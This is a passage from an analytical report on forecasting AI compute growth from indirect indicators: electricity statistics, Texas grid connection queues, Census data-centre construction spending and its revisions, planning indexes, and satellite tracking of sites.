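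US electricity demand is growing again after a long flat period. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) cites official figures that put growth at 1.7 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 0.1 percent between 2005 and 2019. At today's level of demand, 1.7 percent is about 70 TWh a year, or what eight 1-gigawatt sites would use at full power. But industry also contributed to the growth, so the national figures cannot show how much came from AI.

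Even figures for data centres alone dilute AI's electricity use with that of other computing. The IEA puts data centres' worldwide use at about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. That is a rise of 17 percent, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled. These growth rates are compatible, because if compute triples and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, AI's electricity use grows only about 2.1-fold. If all other data-centre use stayed flat and AI accounted for the whole increase of 70 TWh, AI's use would have risen from about 61 TWh to 131 TWh, or from 15 to 27 percent of the total.

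An average draw of 15 gigawatts through the year would use 131 TWh. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need 30 gigawatts at full power. An average of half that is plausible, because many of the chips arrived late in the year and few run at full power all the time. If other computing also grew, AI used less than 131 TWh.

### How the official figures are made

The main American series comes from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), a government statistics agency. It collects sales figures from a sample of utilities every month and from all of them every year. The monthly figures, by state and type of customer, appear about two months after the month they cover. Utilities meter their sales, so this series is closer to a measurement than the other official ones. But the EIA's sales data have no separate category for data centres, most of which count as commercial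 customers, along with offices, shops and hospitals.

The Berkeley estimates cover only data centres, but they are modelled rather than measured. The model starts with market researchers' figures for server and chip shipments, adds each year's shipments to the stock, and removes AI servers after five years. It multiplies the remaining servers by an assumed average power, then adds storage, networking and cooling. The estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, up 14 percent from 2023 and equal to 4.7 percent of American electricity consumption.

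The team published that figure in June 2026, eighteen months after the end of the year it describes. Their shipment data stopped in the third quarter of 2025, so they treat their 22 percent growth estimate for 2025 as partly a projection. They also lowered their estimates for earlier years slightly, mainly because the market researchers had cut their estimates of GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024. A forecaster who tests the series against past compute should therefore use the values available at the time.

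Some of the inputs are crude. For lack of better data, the main estimate assumes that every custom AI chip, including all of Google's TPUs, goes to the United States, although Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The shipment forecasts matter even more for projections. In early 2025 the IEA, using broadly the same method, projected that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than the Berkeley team's 649. Smith and colleagues think the gap shows how much such projections depend on assumed shipments.

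The IEA's world figures are modelled too. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the agency's November 2026 outlook, says the IEA used AI server shipments and satellite images of 93 large AI sites. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh in 2030 and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase.

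The capacity of the 93 sites rose tenfold in 24 months, or 3.2-fold a year, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026. Total data-centre consumption grew 17 percent a year. But the agency picked purpose-built AI sites, many of them still under construction, and these will always grow faster than the industry as a whole. The agency also inferred the 17 gigawatts, which is potential capacity. Consumption can be far below capacity. TRT Haber gives 120 gigawatts for all the world's data centres, which would use about 1,050 TWh a year at full power, more than twice what they used in 2025.

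| Series | Measured or modelled | Delay | Main weakness for tracking AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA sales by state | Mostly measured | About two months | Mixes data centres with other commercial customers |
| Berkeley estimates for US data centres | Modelled from shipments | About 18 months | Depends on assumed power and use |
| IEA estimates for world data centres | Modelled from shipments and satellite images | Months | Includes all other computing |
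| One utility's sales to data centres | Measured | Depends on the utility | Covers one area, and few large customers |
| One site's meter | Measured | None for the operator | Rarely public |

The two modelled series are built largely from chip and server shipments, so they cannot give independent evidence about chips. Utility and site data avoid this problem and would be the most informative for a forecaster, but a utility with only one or two large data centres may keep their electricity use confidential to protect its customers.

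Sales figures also leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used on-site gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. If a site grows from 100 to 300 megawatts and generates half of the new total itself, its consumption triples, but the utility's sales to it rise by only 50 percent. The Berkeley model would include the whole increase because it is based on the number of servers, wherever their power comes from.

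Sales statistics miss electricity that power plants supply directly to data centres, and this gap could become large. In August 2026 there were plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. Some of these plants will feed the grid and some will never open. But if only a tenth of the capacity supplied data centres directly, sales statistics would miss the output of 18 gigawatts of capacity, more than the combined September 2026 capacity of the 93 sites that the IEA tracks.

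### A comparison of American states

State electricity data are a compromise between national totals, in which data centres' use is diluted, and site readings, which are unavailable. An economics thesis used EIA data on commercial electricity sales from 2010 to 2024 to compare states that have many data centres with the rest. It used difference-in-differences, a method that measures how much the gap between two groups changed after a given date, in this case 2020. It allowed for a trend shared by all states and a separate trend in the data-centre states, where sales might already have been growing faster.

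After 2020, commercial electricity use grew by about 10.5 percentage points more in total in the data-centre states than in the others. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level and persisted under other specifications. In a hypothetical state with annual commercial sales of 50 TWh, 10.5 percent would be 5.25 TWh, or a constant load of about 600 megawatts.

The result is good evidence that growth in commercial electricity sales sped up in data-centre states, but weaker evidence that AI was the reason. The pandemic emptied offices and shops in 2020, and some states recovered faster than others. States that attract data centres may also attract people and other businesses. Sales figures do not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing, which was expanding at the same time.

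The thesis data end in December 2024, so most of the growth they record came before the largest AI sites opened. Epoch AI starts its power trend only in mid-2024, because the AI investment boom began to deliver completed data centres then. The thesis also did not measure compute or test whether electricity use changed before compute did. Electricity sales for 2025 and 2026 would allow a better test, especially one that grouped states by the AI capacity that opened there instead of by data centres of every kind.

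## Grid connection requests and utility load forecasts

A developer has to apply to the local utility for grid power long before a large data centre draws any. The application, called a large-load connection request, gives the site's location, maximum power demand and target start date. The utility then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra demand, and what it would have to build if they can't. Requests give some of the earliest notice of new data centres, but developers may never build most of the capacity they ask for.

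Texas is a useful case because its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), publishes figures for each stage of its queue. In June 2026 it was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests, nearly 89 percent of them from data centres (Texas Energy Report, 2026). *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) gives the grid's record demand as 91.1 gigawatts, set on 22 July 2026.

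### Why one project can appear in several queues

Filing a request costs little compared with building a data centre. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* lists what the utility AEP Texas asks of applicants, including a study fee, construction money up front, and evidence that they can pay and that they control the site. An option to buy the land can count as site control. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large projects also had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to enter ERCOT's latest study. That is $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. At Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and a PUE of 1.4, the finished site would cost about $13.6 billion, so the security is less than 0.2 percent of that.

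A developer that doesn't know which utility can connect it soonest has good reason to apply to several and build wherever power is available first. Each utility counts its own requests, so adding the queues together counts the project more than once. Texas now makes applicants disclose any "substantially similar" requests, which should reveal duplicates from one developer but not requests from rival developers seeking the same customer. If three developers each plan a 1-gigawatt campus, hoping to lease it to the same AI company, the queue includes three real sites totalling 3 gigawatts, but only one will get that tenant.

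National counts have similar problems. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 gigawatts of planned data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2025, but only about a third of that capacity was in active development.

### How requests become a forecast

Utilities use connection requests to forecast demand, and grid operators use those forecasts to plan new lines. In Texas, utilities report large loads that are backed by a signed contract or by a letter from a company officer. The grid operator, ERCOT, adds both to a base forecast driven by the economy.

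The totals have risen quickly. In April 2025, the utilities' reports implied a peak of 208 gigawatts in 2030, which ERCOT cut to 138, according to Utility Dive. A year later, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave preliminary figures of 278 gigawatts for 2029 and 368 for 2032. The 2029 figure alone was a third higher than the 208 gigawatts previously reported for 2030. ERCOT described the new figures as "not a prediction of what will be built" and told its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, that it had concerns about using them for planning.

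ERCOT offered the commission two ways to reduce the forecast. One was to apply a historical realisation rate, meaning the share of computing projects due to start drawing power by 1 March 2026 that had done so. The other was to count only projects that qualified for a new study called Batch Zero. In June the commission chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to use the most advanced group of projects in it. That choice may suit a transmission planner, but the realisation rate would be more useful for forecasting compute because it compares earlier plans with outcomes.

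### What survived each filter in Texas

Most requests had not got far when ERCOT (2026) published this breakdown in its April report.

| Status | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72.0% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21.0% |
| Connection requirements met | 22.0 | 4.9% |
| Approved but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

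Many of the requests are too recent for the projects to have been built, so the 1.3 percent isn't a completion rate. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) also defines an operating project's size as the highest power it has drawn so far, not the power it requested. A project that requested 1,000 megawatts and has drawn at most 450 would therefore count as 450.

Texas had already tried to discourage weak applications with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. The bill required applicants to disclose similar requests and aimed to stop other customers from paying an unfair share of the cost of connecting large loads. The queue kept growing, from just under 72 gigawatts to over 200 in the eleven months to October 2025, according to *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026). In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), put it at about 474 gigawatts in June 2026.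 But the law was not yet fully in force. The commission's staff did not propose a standard connection contract until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

Before Batch Zero, utilities studied projects one at a time and often had to repeat the work when a neighbouring project changed, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* (2026). ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reports that this system was meant for 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025. Batch Zero studies all qualifying projects together. The most mature projects, called "base load", keep their full request. For "studied load", ERCOT works out how much power the grid can reliably supply each year. The rest must wait for a later batch.

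| Group | 28 July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 65 GW (150 projects) | 66.4 GW (204 projects) |
| Base or studied, undecided | 25 GW (49) | – |
| Studied load | 114 GW (127) | 127.9 GW (158) |
| Excluded | 294 GW (362) | 302.2 GW (373) |

Of the 294 gigawatts excluded in July, 274 were left out for lack of a study and the other 20 for lack of technical models. The July figures came before ERCOT had reviewed all the application materials, including proof of financial security. By September, the amount included had fallen only from about 204 to 194 gigawatts, so the security payment of $50,000 per megawatt seems to have removed little at that stage, although some developers may have given up earlier to avoid paying it. Excluded projects are not necessarily speculative, since a serious project that started late would also lack a study.

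In June, ERCOT expected "roughly 100+" gigawatts to qualify, but nearly twice that did. The September numbers were provisional. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives 191.8 gigawatts for the same 362 included projects and quotes an ERCOT official who expected disputes to change the figures.

The third filter is an audit that Governor Greg Abbott ordered on 3 August 2026. ERCOT is checking documents such as leases, equipment orders and construction contracts, and will disqualify projects that fail or don't reply. ERCOT also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. This held up 17 projects that had completed every other step, with a planned peak of 6.6 gigawatts over five years.

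ERCOT had not released the results of its audit by 3 December, so outsiders do not know how much of the 194 gigawatts will remain after it. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and discuss the findings with the commission on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Outsiders may learn little about individual projects, because only six of more than 400 had agreed to publish their answers to the audit's survey. The rules could also change again, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

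### Discounting a queue

A forecaster can convert a queue into an expected amount of capacity by removing duplicates, multiplying each remaining request by its chance of completion and adding the results:

expected capacity = (size₁ × chance₁) + (size₂ × chance₂) + …

This made-up queue contains 10 gigawatts of requests.

| Request | Size (GW) | Assumed chance | Expected (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: under construction | 1.0 | 90% | 0.90 |
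| B: study finished, security posted | 1.5 | 60% | 0.90 |
| C: same project as B, at another utility | 1.5 | Removed | 0 |
| D: under review | 2.0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| E: no study | 4.0 | 5% | 0.20 |
| Total | 10.0 | | 2.50 |

The expected capacity is a quarter of the headline total. If the forecaster missed the duplicate and gave C the same 60 percent chance as B, the estimate would rise to 3.4 gigawatts. Raising E's chance from 5 to 25 percent would add 0.8 gigawatts, while treating A as certain would add only 0.1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the early requests, which the forecaster knows least about.

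The same calculation on ERCOT's September figures gives a wide range. The chances below are illustrative, and the totals still include any duplicates.

| Chance for base load | Chance for studied load | Chance for excluded load | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2% | 71 GW |
| 80% | 40% | 5% | 119 GW |
| 95% | 60% | 15% | 185 GW |

None of the three rows is obviously unreasonable, but the highest result is 2.6 times the lowest. In the middle row, raising the assumed chance of completion for excluded projects from 5 to 15 percent would add 30 gigawatts, while assuming that every base-load project is completed would add only 13.

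A success rate is useful only for requests at a similar stage to those it came from. The energy consultancy Ascend estimated that total Texas demand would reach 120 gigawatts in 2030, assuming that 55.4 percent of proposed loads would succeed and allowing for delays. Applying the same rate to all 496.5 gigawatts in the September figures would give 275 gigawatts of new and existing large loads alone, three times the record peak.

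The expected value also doesn't show how much the outcome could vary. Suppose a queue has 100 projects of 1 gigawatt, each with a 50 percent chance of being built. The expected capacity is 50 gigawatts, and if the projects succeed or fail independently, the total will fall between 40 and 60 gigawatts about 95 percent of the time. If they all depend on the same decision, the total could be 0 or 100. Texas projects are somewhere in between, since a statewide pause or a fall in demand for AI would affect many of them at once.

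### How earlier forecasts turned out

The 2026 forecast can be partly tested against its first year. The utilities' figures implied a peak of up to 112 gigawatts in 2026, which ERCOT thought very unlikely and reduced to between 90 and 98, according to the environmental group Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026). The July record of 91.1 gigawatts was near the bottom of ERCOT's range, and the utilities' figure was 23 percent too high. A single summer is weak evidence because peak demand depends on the weather, but an error that large so close to the date is a reason to doubt the figures for 2032.

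In February 2026, Utility Dive reported that the utility group AEP had halved its forecast of data-centre demand, but that manufacturers in Ohio thought AEP was still overstating demand. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, cites that report as evidence of overestimation.

A study by the consultancy DNV and ERCOT staff found that grid connection requests "far exceed" what developers build, but did not give a completion rate. The team checked samples of Texas projects against permits, satellite images, press reports and interviews with developers. For its short-term forecast, it relied mainly on publicly announced projects, which it considered more likely to go ahead than the unidentified ones in the request log.

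When projects are finished made an even larger difference than whether they are finished. In the study's base case, Texas has 35.8 gigawatts of installed data-centre capacity in 2027. The low case delays projects by one or two years and allows for some failures, which cuts that figure by almost half, to 19.4 gigawatts. Both cases reach about 45 gigawatts by 2030, so a forecaster could correctly predict which projects developers will finish and still be far off about 2027.

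Finished sites also drew much less power than they were approved to use. Rosenberg and colleagues had readings from 54 Texas data centres, and among those with a long enough record, the average peak levelled off at 40 to 50 percent of the approved connection after about two years. If the base-load projects in Batch Zero, which requested 66.4 gigawatts, did the same, their individual peaks would add up to 27 to 33 gigawatts. That may be too low for AI, because only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centres.

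Much of the load is unrelated to AI. The study put cryptocurrency mines at 51 percent of Texas data-centre peak load in 2025, and projected that their share would fall to 23 percent by 2035. Some miners are converting their sites to cloud computing, so a site can add AI compute without a new connection request.

### Why utilities plan for high demand

Utilities have a reasonable case for planning on more demand than a neutral forecaster would expect. ERCOT notes that developers can now build large projects faster than the existing process can study and approve the transmission lines to serve them. If a utility waits until a data centre is certain to be built, the line may arrive years late. Some of the demand is also already visible. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, expects its load to grow by 50 percent by the end of 2029 and thinks 14 gigawatts of its large-load requests are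 likely to qualify for Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

If planners overestimate demand, other customers may pay for lines that nobody needs. In December 2025 ERCOT approved transmission projects worth an estimated $9 billion, partly because of growth in large loads. Utilities earn regulated returns on what they build, so they have a financial reason to prefer high forecasts. The contract proposed in Texas would reduce the risk to other customers by making developers pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill tied to the power they contracted for.

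This argument justifies building for a high case, but it doesn't make the high case likely. A utility forecast designed to avoid shortages is a poor central estimate of future data-centre capacity and an even worse estimate of AI compute.

### Which parts of the queue are useful

The full queue may give the longest warning. Developers told Rosenberg and colleagues that planning and permitting in Texas take four to six years and construction another 1.5 to 2.5. But most applicants in ERCOT's data expect to be operating by 2030. Unless they began planning well before they applied, many of those dates are too optimistic.

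Growth in the connection queue is a poor guide to growth in finished data centres. Installed data-centre capacity in the ERCOT region rose by 55 percent between August 2024 and July 2025, while the queue nearly tripled over the eleven months to October. Totals can also change for administrative reasons. Developers may hurry to file before a deadline, and ERCOT's switch to counting only base-load projects will lower its published forecast even if no developer cancels a project. The queue can also understate growth because it generally excludes data centres that generate all their own power and have no grid connection.

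Projects close to switching on give forecasters less advance notice but are a more reliable indicator. A large load in Texas can't start until ERCOT has included it in a quarterly study of grid stability. In August 2026, ERCOT expected six loads totalling about 2 gigawatts in the study for projects due to start in the first quarter of 2027, and thought another 6.9 gigawatts might be eligible for the second-quarter study. The deadlines for these studies fall five to eight months before the planned start dates. Forecasters can compare the lists with the loads that start in 2027, although the governor's pause may delay projects that were otherwise ready.

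## Construction spending and counts of capacity under construction

Construction statistics include a data centre once its developer starts to build. The main US source is the Census Bureau's monthly estimate of spending on private data-centre construction, which begins in January 2014. The estimate for October 2026 was a record $105.2 billion at an annual rate, 94 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026). An annual rate is one month's spending, adjusted for the usual seasonal pattern and multiplied by twelve.

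### What the series counts

The Census Bureau measures "value put in place", the value of work done on site during the month. Its *Definitions of Construction* includes materials, labour, design, overheads and the contractor's profit in that value. Work counts in the month it is done, regardless of when the project began or when the contractor is paid. A $1.2 billion building that takes a year of steady work would therefore add $100 million to each month's figure, rather than $1.2 billion when it opens.

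The Bureau's definition excludes land, servers and racks, and puts power plants and transmission lines in a separate category. It includes electrical work, central air conditioning and emergency backup power, so it covers more than the "shells" that Axios (2026) describes. These systems are expensive in an AI data centre. Jacobs, in *Data centers are now the fastest-growing part of US construction*, cites a builder who said that the electrical infrastructure "more than doubles" the cost of construction compared with a conventional large property.

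Epoch AI assumes that data centres cost $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $12 billion remains after servers and networking. If the Census series captured all of that $12 billion, October's rate of spending would pay for almost 9 gigawatts a year. This estimate is rough, because the $12 billion may include items that the Bureau leaves out and the series also covers data centres unrelated to AI.

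Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) explains that the US Census Bureau samples projects from lists kept by Dodge, a construction-data company. The Bureau then asks the owners to report the value of work done each month until the project is complete. Its press release counts data centres in the private office category. The separate data-centre figures are in a spreadsheet on the Bureau's website, according to AGC's *Construction spending edges up in April; ConstructConnect reports growth in year-to-date starts* (2026).

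### A slow year, then a surge

Data-centre construction spending rose by 50 percent in 2024, according to Reuters' *US data center build hits record as AI demand surges* (2025), but growth then seemed to slow. The first estimate for June 2025 was 30 percent higher than a year earlier. The increase for October 2025 was 18.4 percent, according to The Real Deal's *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026). Year-on-year growth was 31 percent in January 2026, 28 percent in April and 23 percent in May. Spending in May was 0.6 percent higher than in April, according to KPMG's *Construction spending lags overall* (2026).

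Spending then grew by at least 8 percent in each of the five months from June to October, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*. At the pace of those five months, spending would rise 210 percent in a year.

The surge is too large to be sampling noise. The Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points for the monthly change in private office construction spending, which rose 5.5 percent in September. But the Bureau warns that a trend in a single category can take as long as eight months to establish, and later revisions considerably changed its estimates for the slow year.

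### How much the first estimates changed

| Month | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $3.7 billion for the month | $49.05 billion annual rate |
| January 2026 | $46.9 billion annual rate | About $55.5 billion annual rate |
| May 2026 | 23% above a year earlier | 36% above |
| June 2026 | 46% above | 55% above |
| July 2026 | Nearly 60% above | 65% above |
| September 2026 | $96 billion annual rate | $97.4 billion annual rate |

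Richter's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* puts data-centre construction spending at $3.7 billion for August 2025. Multiplying by twelve gives $44.4 billion, which can be compared with the August figure in Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. The revision looks like 10 percent, but Richter does not say whether the $3.7 billion was seasonally adjusted, and builders do more work in August than in an average month.

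For private offices, a category that includes data centres, the Bureau reported unadjusted spending of $12.27 billion in August 2026, or $147 billion when multiplied by twelve. The seasonally adjusted annual rate was $138 billion, so the unadjusted figure overstated the annual rate by 6.6 percent. If the same correction applies to the first estimate of $3.7 billion, that estimate was equivalent to about $41.6 billion a year, and the revision was 18 percent.

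Both figures for January 2026 are annual rates, so they don't have this ambiguity. In April, Construction Owners' *Data Centers Overtake Office Construction* (2026) put January spending at $46.9 billion. By December, according to EconoTimes, spending had risen $49.7 billion since the start of the year, which implies about $55.5 billion for January. This is also an 18 percent upward revision, so the larger figure for August is plausible.

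Part of the change came from the Bureau's annual revision. Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* notes that in July 2026 the Bureau revised its unadjusted data back to January 2024 and its adjusted data back to January 2019. But the Bureau later raised its estimate for May 2026, which had first appeared in that same July release.

All six revisions in the table were upwards, possibly because the Census Bureau learns of some projects late, which would make its first estimates too low when many new ones are starting. The Bureau's *Latest News* records that in 2019 it adjusted several months of data to add projects it had missed. A forecaster could raise new estimates to allow for this, but the error may differ in size, or even direction, if building slows.

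According to an analysis based on the early figures from the third quarter of 2026, reported in Contractor's *Power, Tariffs and Labor are Reshaping the Nonresidential Construction Market*, grid delays were "throttling" new data centres and spending was growing by about 23 percent. Grid delays are real, but spending was already growing much faster than that. The forecasting firm FMI had also expected growth of 23 percent for 2026 as a whole, which now looks far too low.

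### Allowing for building costs

The Census figures are in current dollars, so some of the growth is inflation, though very little of it up to the middle of 2025. Richter found that construction prices for nonresidential buildings rose 1 percent between the start of 2023 and August 2025, while data-centre spending rose 219 percent.

Costs have risen faster since then. The quarterly changes in FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series for nonresidential structures compound to 4.1 percent over the year to mid-2026. Input prices for nonresidential construction rose more, by 8.4 percent in the year to June, according to KPMG's *Power overtakes manufacturing* (2026). If these rates held to October, the 94 percent increase in spending would be 86 percent after inflation on the first measure and 79 percent on the second.

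Neither measure is specific to data centres. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, has no price index for them either. Since its 2025 update, it has used the average of the indexes for industrial buildings and warehouses (BEA, 2025). Warehouses need little of the cooling and electrical equipment used in AI data centres, so this average could miss a rise in the price of that equipment.

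ConstructConnect, another company that tracks building projects, gives a much larger figure. It found that the average cost of a data centre rose 47 percent, from $665 to $977 per square foot, in about a year to August 2025. If costs had risen at the same rate in the year to October 2026, spending growth of 94 percent would have bought only 32 percent more floor space. But AI data centres put more power and cooling into each square foot, so part of that rise pays for extra computing capacity. Construction cost per megawatt would be more useful for forecasting compute, but none of these price series gives it.

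### What the series would have predicted

To turn construction spending into a forecast of compute, an analyst also has to allow for better chips:

growth in compute added = growth in construction after inflation × growth in compute per megawatt

This assumes that the construction cost per megawatt rises only with inflation, and that AI's share of data-centre building stays the same.

The first estimates from October 2025 to May 2026 showed construction spending growing by 18 to 31 percent a year. If compute per megawatt grows about 1.4-fold a year, and ignoring inflation, the formula gives growth of 1.7- to 1.8-fold in the compute added each year. Epoch AI estimates that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who trusted the construction series would have predicted a sharp slowdown, and the forecast would have been about 30 percent too low after one year.

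The revisions explain some of this error, and the mix of buildings could explain much of the rest. Suppose that AI data centres accounted for 30 percent of spending and grew by 80 percent, while spending on all the others stayed flat. Total spending would rise by only 24 percent, but the 1.8-fold growth in AI construction, multiplied by 1.4, would match the observed 2.5-fold growth in compute. These figures are hypothetical, and we can't check them against the Census series because it does not separate AI buildings from the rest. Chips can also go into existing buildings or to other countries.

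The same formula now gives a forecast of 2.6-fold growth (1.86, for 86 percent growth after inflation, times 1.4), which is close to the existing trend. Using the pace of the last five months instead of the last twelve would give more than fourfold growth. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the surge continues, which we cannot tell from the series.

Construction spending gives modest warning of new capacity. The first building at Abilene took sixteen months from land clearing to full operation. If builders spread their work evenly over that time, the average dollar was spent eight months before the building was running. The Bureau published October's figure on 1 December, so about six months of that lead would remain. Publication can also fall behind, as in early February 2026, when the latest month available was still October 2025.

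### Planning indexes and construction starts

Planning data should give more warning, because developers plan a building before they pay for construction. The best-known series is the Dodge Momentum Index, which tracks the value of nonresidential building projects entering planning, averaged over three months and scaled so that 2000 equals 100. EC&M's *Data Centers Continue to Dominate Construction Pipeline* reports that the index stood at 250.5 in March 2026 and that it leads spending on nonresidential buildings by 12 to 18 months. Dodge attributed the March rise almost entirely to data centres.

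EC&M cites no test of the claimed lead, but recent data allow a rough one. The index was 36 percent higher in the first eleven months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to *Weekly Construction Market Intelligence* (Peritus, 2025). If the claim is right, spending should have risen clearly by the autumn of 2026. Total spending across the Census Bureau's categories for commercial and institutional buildings, public and private, rose 5 percent in the year to September 2026. Spending on offices, which include data centres, rose by more than the total increase, while spending in the other categories fell by about $10 billion combined.

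So the index correctly indicated the direction of the change but was a poor guide to its size. This is unsurprising, because developers abandon some planned projects and spread spending on others over several years. Data-centre spending also began to surge about when expected for projects planned in the first half of 2025. But a single episode can't show whether the lead is 12 or 18 months, or whether it is reliable.

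The two series also share a source. The Bureau picks its sample from Dodge's project lists, so both could miss a project that Dodge has not found. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent surveys.

Construction starts come between planning and spending, and in 2026 they gave a useful early signal of a surge in spending. AGC, a contractors' association, reported at the start of June that ConstructConnect had counted a 214 percent rise in combined office and data-centre starts in the first four months of the year. The Census estimate for April, in the same bulletin, showed data-centre spending up only 28 percent. The surge first appeared about two months later, in the June figures.

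Dodge's data, by contrast, showed starts for offices and data centres falling by 16 percent in March. Construction Citizen notes that Dodge and ConstructConnect often report very different totals. A single project can also dominate the data. Virginia ranked first in ConstructConnect's figures for the year to August 2025 mainly because of one $11 billion Amazon project.

### Contractors' backlogs

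Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade group, asks its members each month how much work they have under contract, measured in months. The average was 8.7 months in September 2026, according to Contractor's *ABC's Construction Backlog Indicator Surges to 8.7 Months*. The 15 percent of members with data-centre contracts had 11.3 months, about three more than the rest.

A long backlog suggests work will continue for most of the next year, but it is a poor measure of growth. A contractor with $1.1 billion of contracts that completes $100 million of work a month has a backlog of 11 months. If both amounts double, the backlog is still 11 months.

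Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Shows Mixed Trends Amid Data Center Boom*, which covers the June spending figures, gave a backlog of 11.0 months for members with data-centre work. The backlog had barely changed by September, although data-centre spending rose by at least a quarter between June and September. Contractors therefore seem to have signed new work about as fast as they finished old work, which is a good sign for the next few quarters. But the survey counts a company's whole backlog, including any work on other kinds of building.

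### Why CBRE's count fell before spending surged

The property firm CBRE counted 5.99 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 a year earlier. Business Report, summarising a Bloomberg article, described this as the first slowdown since 2020 and linked it to delays with permits, zoning and power. Within six months, construction spending was growing by more than 8 percent a month.

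Part of the conflict comes from comparing a stock with a flow:

capacity under construction at year-end = capacity under construction a year earlier + capacity started − capacity finished

The count of capacity under construction falls whenever developers finish more than they start, even if they are building a great deal. It would fall by 0.36 gigawatts if they started 4 gigawatts and finished 4.36, and by the same amount if they started 10 and finished 10.36, although the second case involves far more construction.

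CBRE's figure is for the end of December, and ConstructConnect recorded its 214 percent jump in starts over the following four months, so some of the summer's spending was probably on projects that had not begun when CBRE did its count.

The third possible explanation is coverage, which is the hardest to check. Business Report does not say which markets or owners the 5.99 gigawatts covers. It gives a vacancy rate of 1.4 percent for "primary markets", and a vacancy rate applies only to space that a landlord leases out. The count may therefore cover mainly leased data centres in established hubs such as northern Virginia. If so, it would miss many of the largest AI sites, which companies build for their own use or in new areas. Business Report says development was moving to places with more land, including Louisiana and Texas.

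Leaving out even one such site could turn a rise into a reported fall. Epoch AI's estimates for Amazon's New Carlisle campus rose by 411 megawatts of IT power between December 2025 and November 2026. If most of that capacity was already under construction at the end of 2025 and CBRE did not count it, including it could offset the whole fall of 360 megawatts. Checking whether gaps in coverage explain the decline would require CBRE's figures by market and type of owner. Without them, the fall is weak evidence about AI construction. A forecaster who treated CBRE's figure as a national total in early 2026 would have expected spending to weaken just before it nearly doubled.

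## Tracking individual sites by satellite image and permit

Analysts follow individual sites, using satellite images and the permits that developers file with local authorities, to work out which company will get new capacity and when. National totals such as construction spending do not include this information. Following sites one at a time takes much more work, but Epoch AI publishes its method in enough detail for outsiders to examine each step.

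### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database. These sources may name only a county, so its researchers have to find the buildings. For example, they knew that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large patch of freshly cleared land there in Google Earth, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in an Ohio business park.

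A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, all close together. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

In November 2025 the database covered 13 American sites, with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By early December 2026 it covered 99 sites, with about 46 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss.

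Epoch AI includes a planned site in its database only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. This rule excludes most of the speculative projects that fill connection queues, but also means the database rarely extends more than two or three years ahead.

### Dating construction from images

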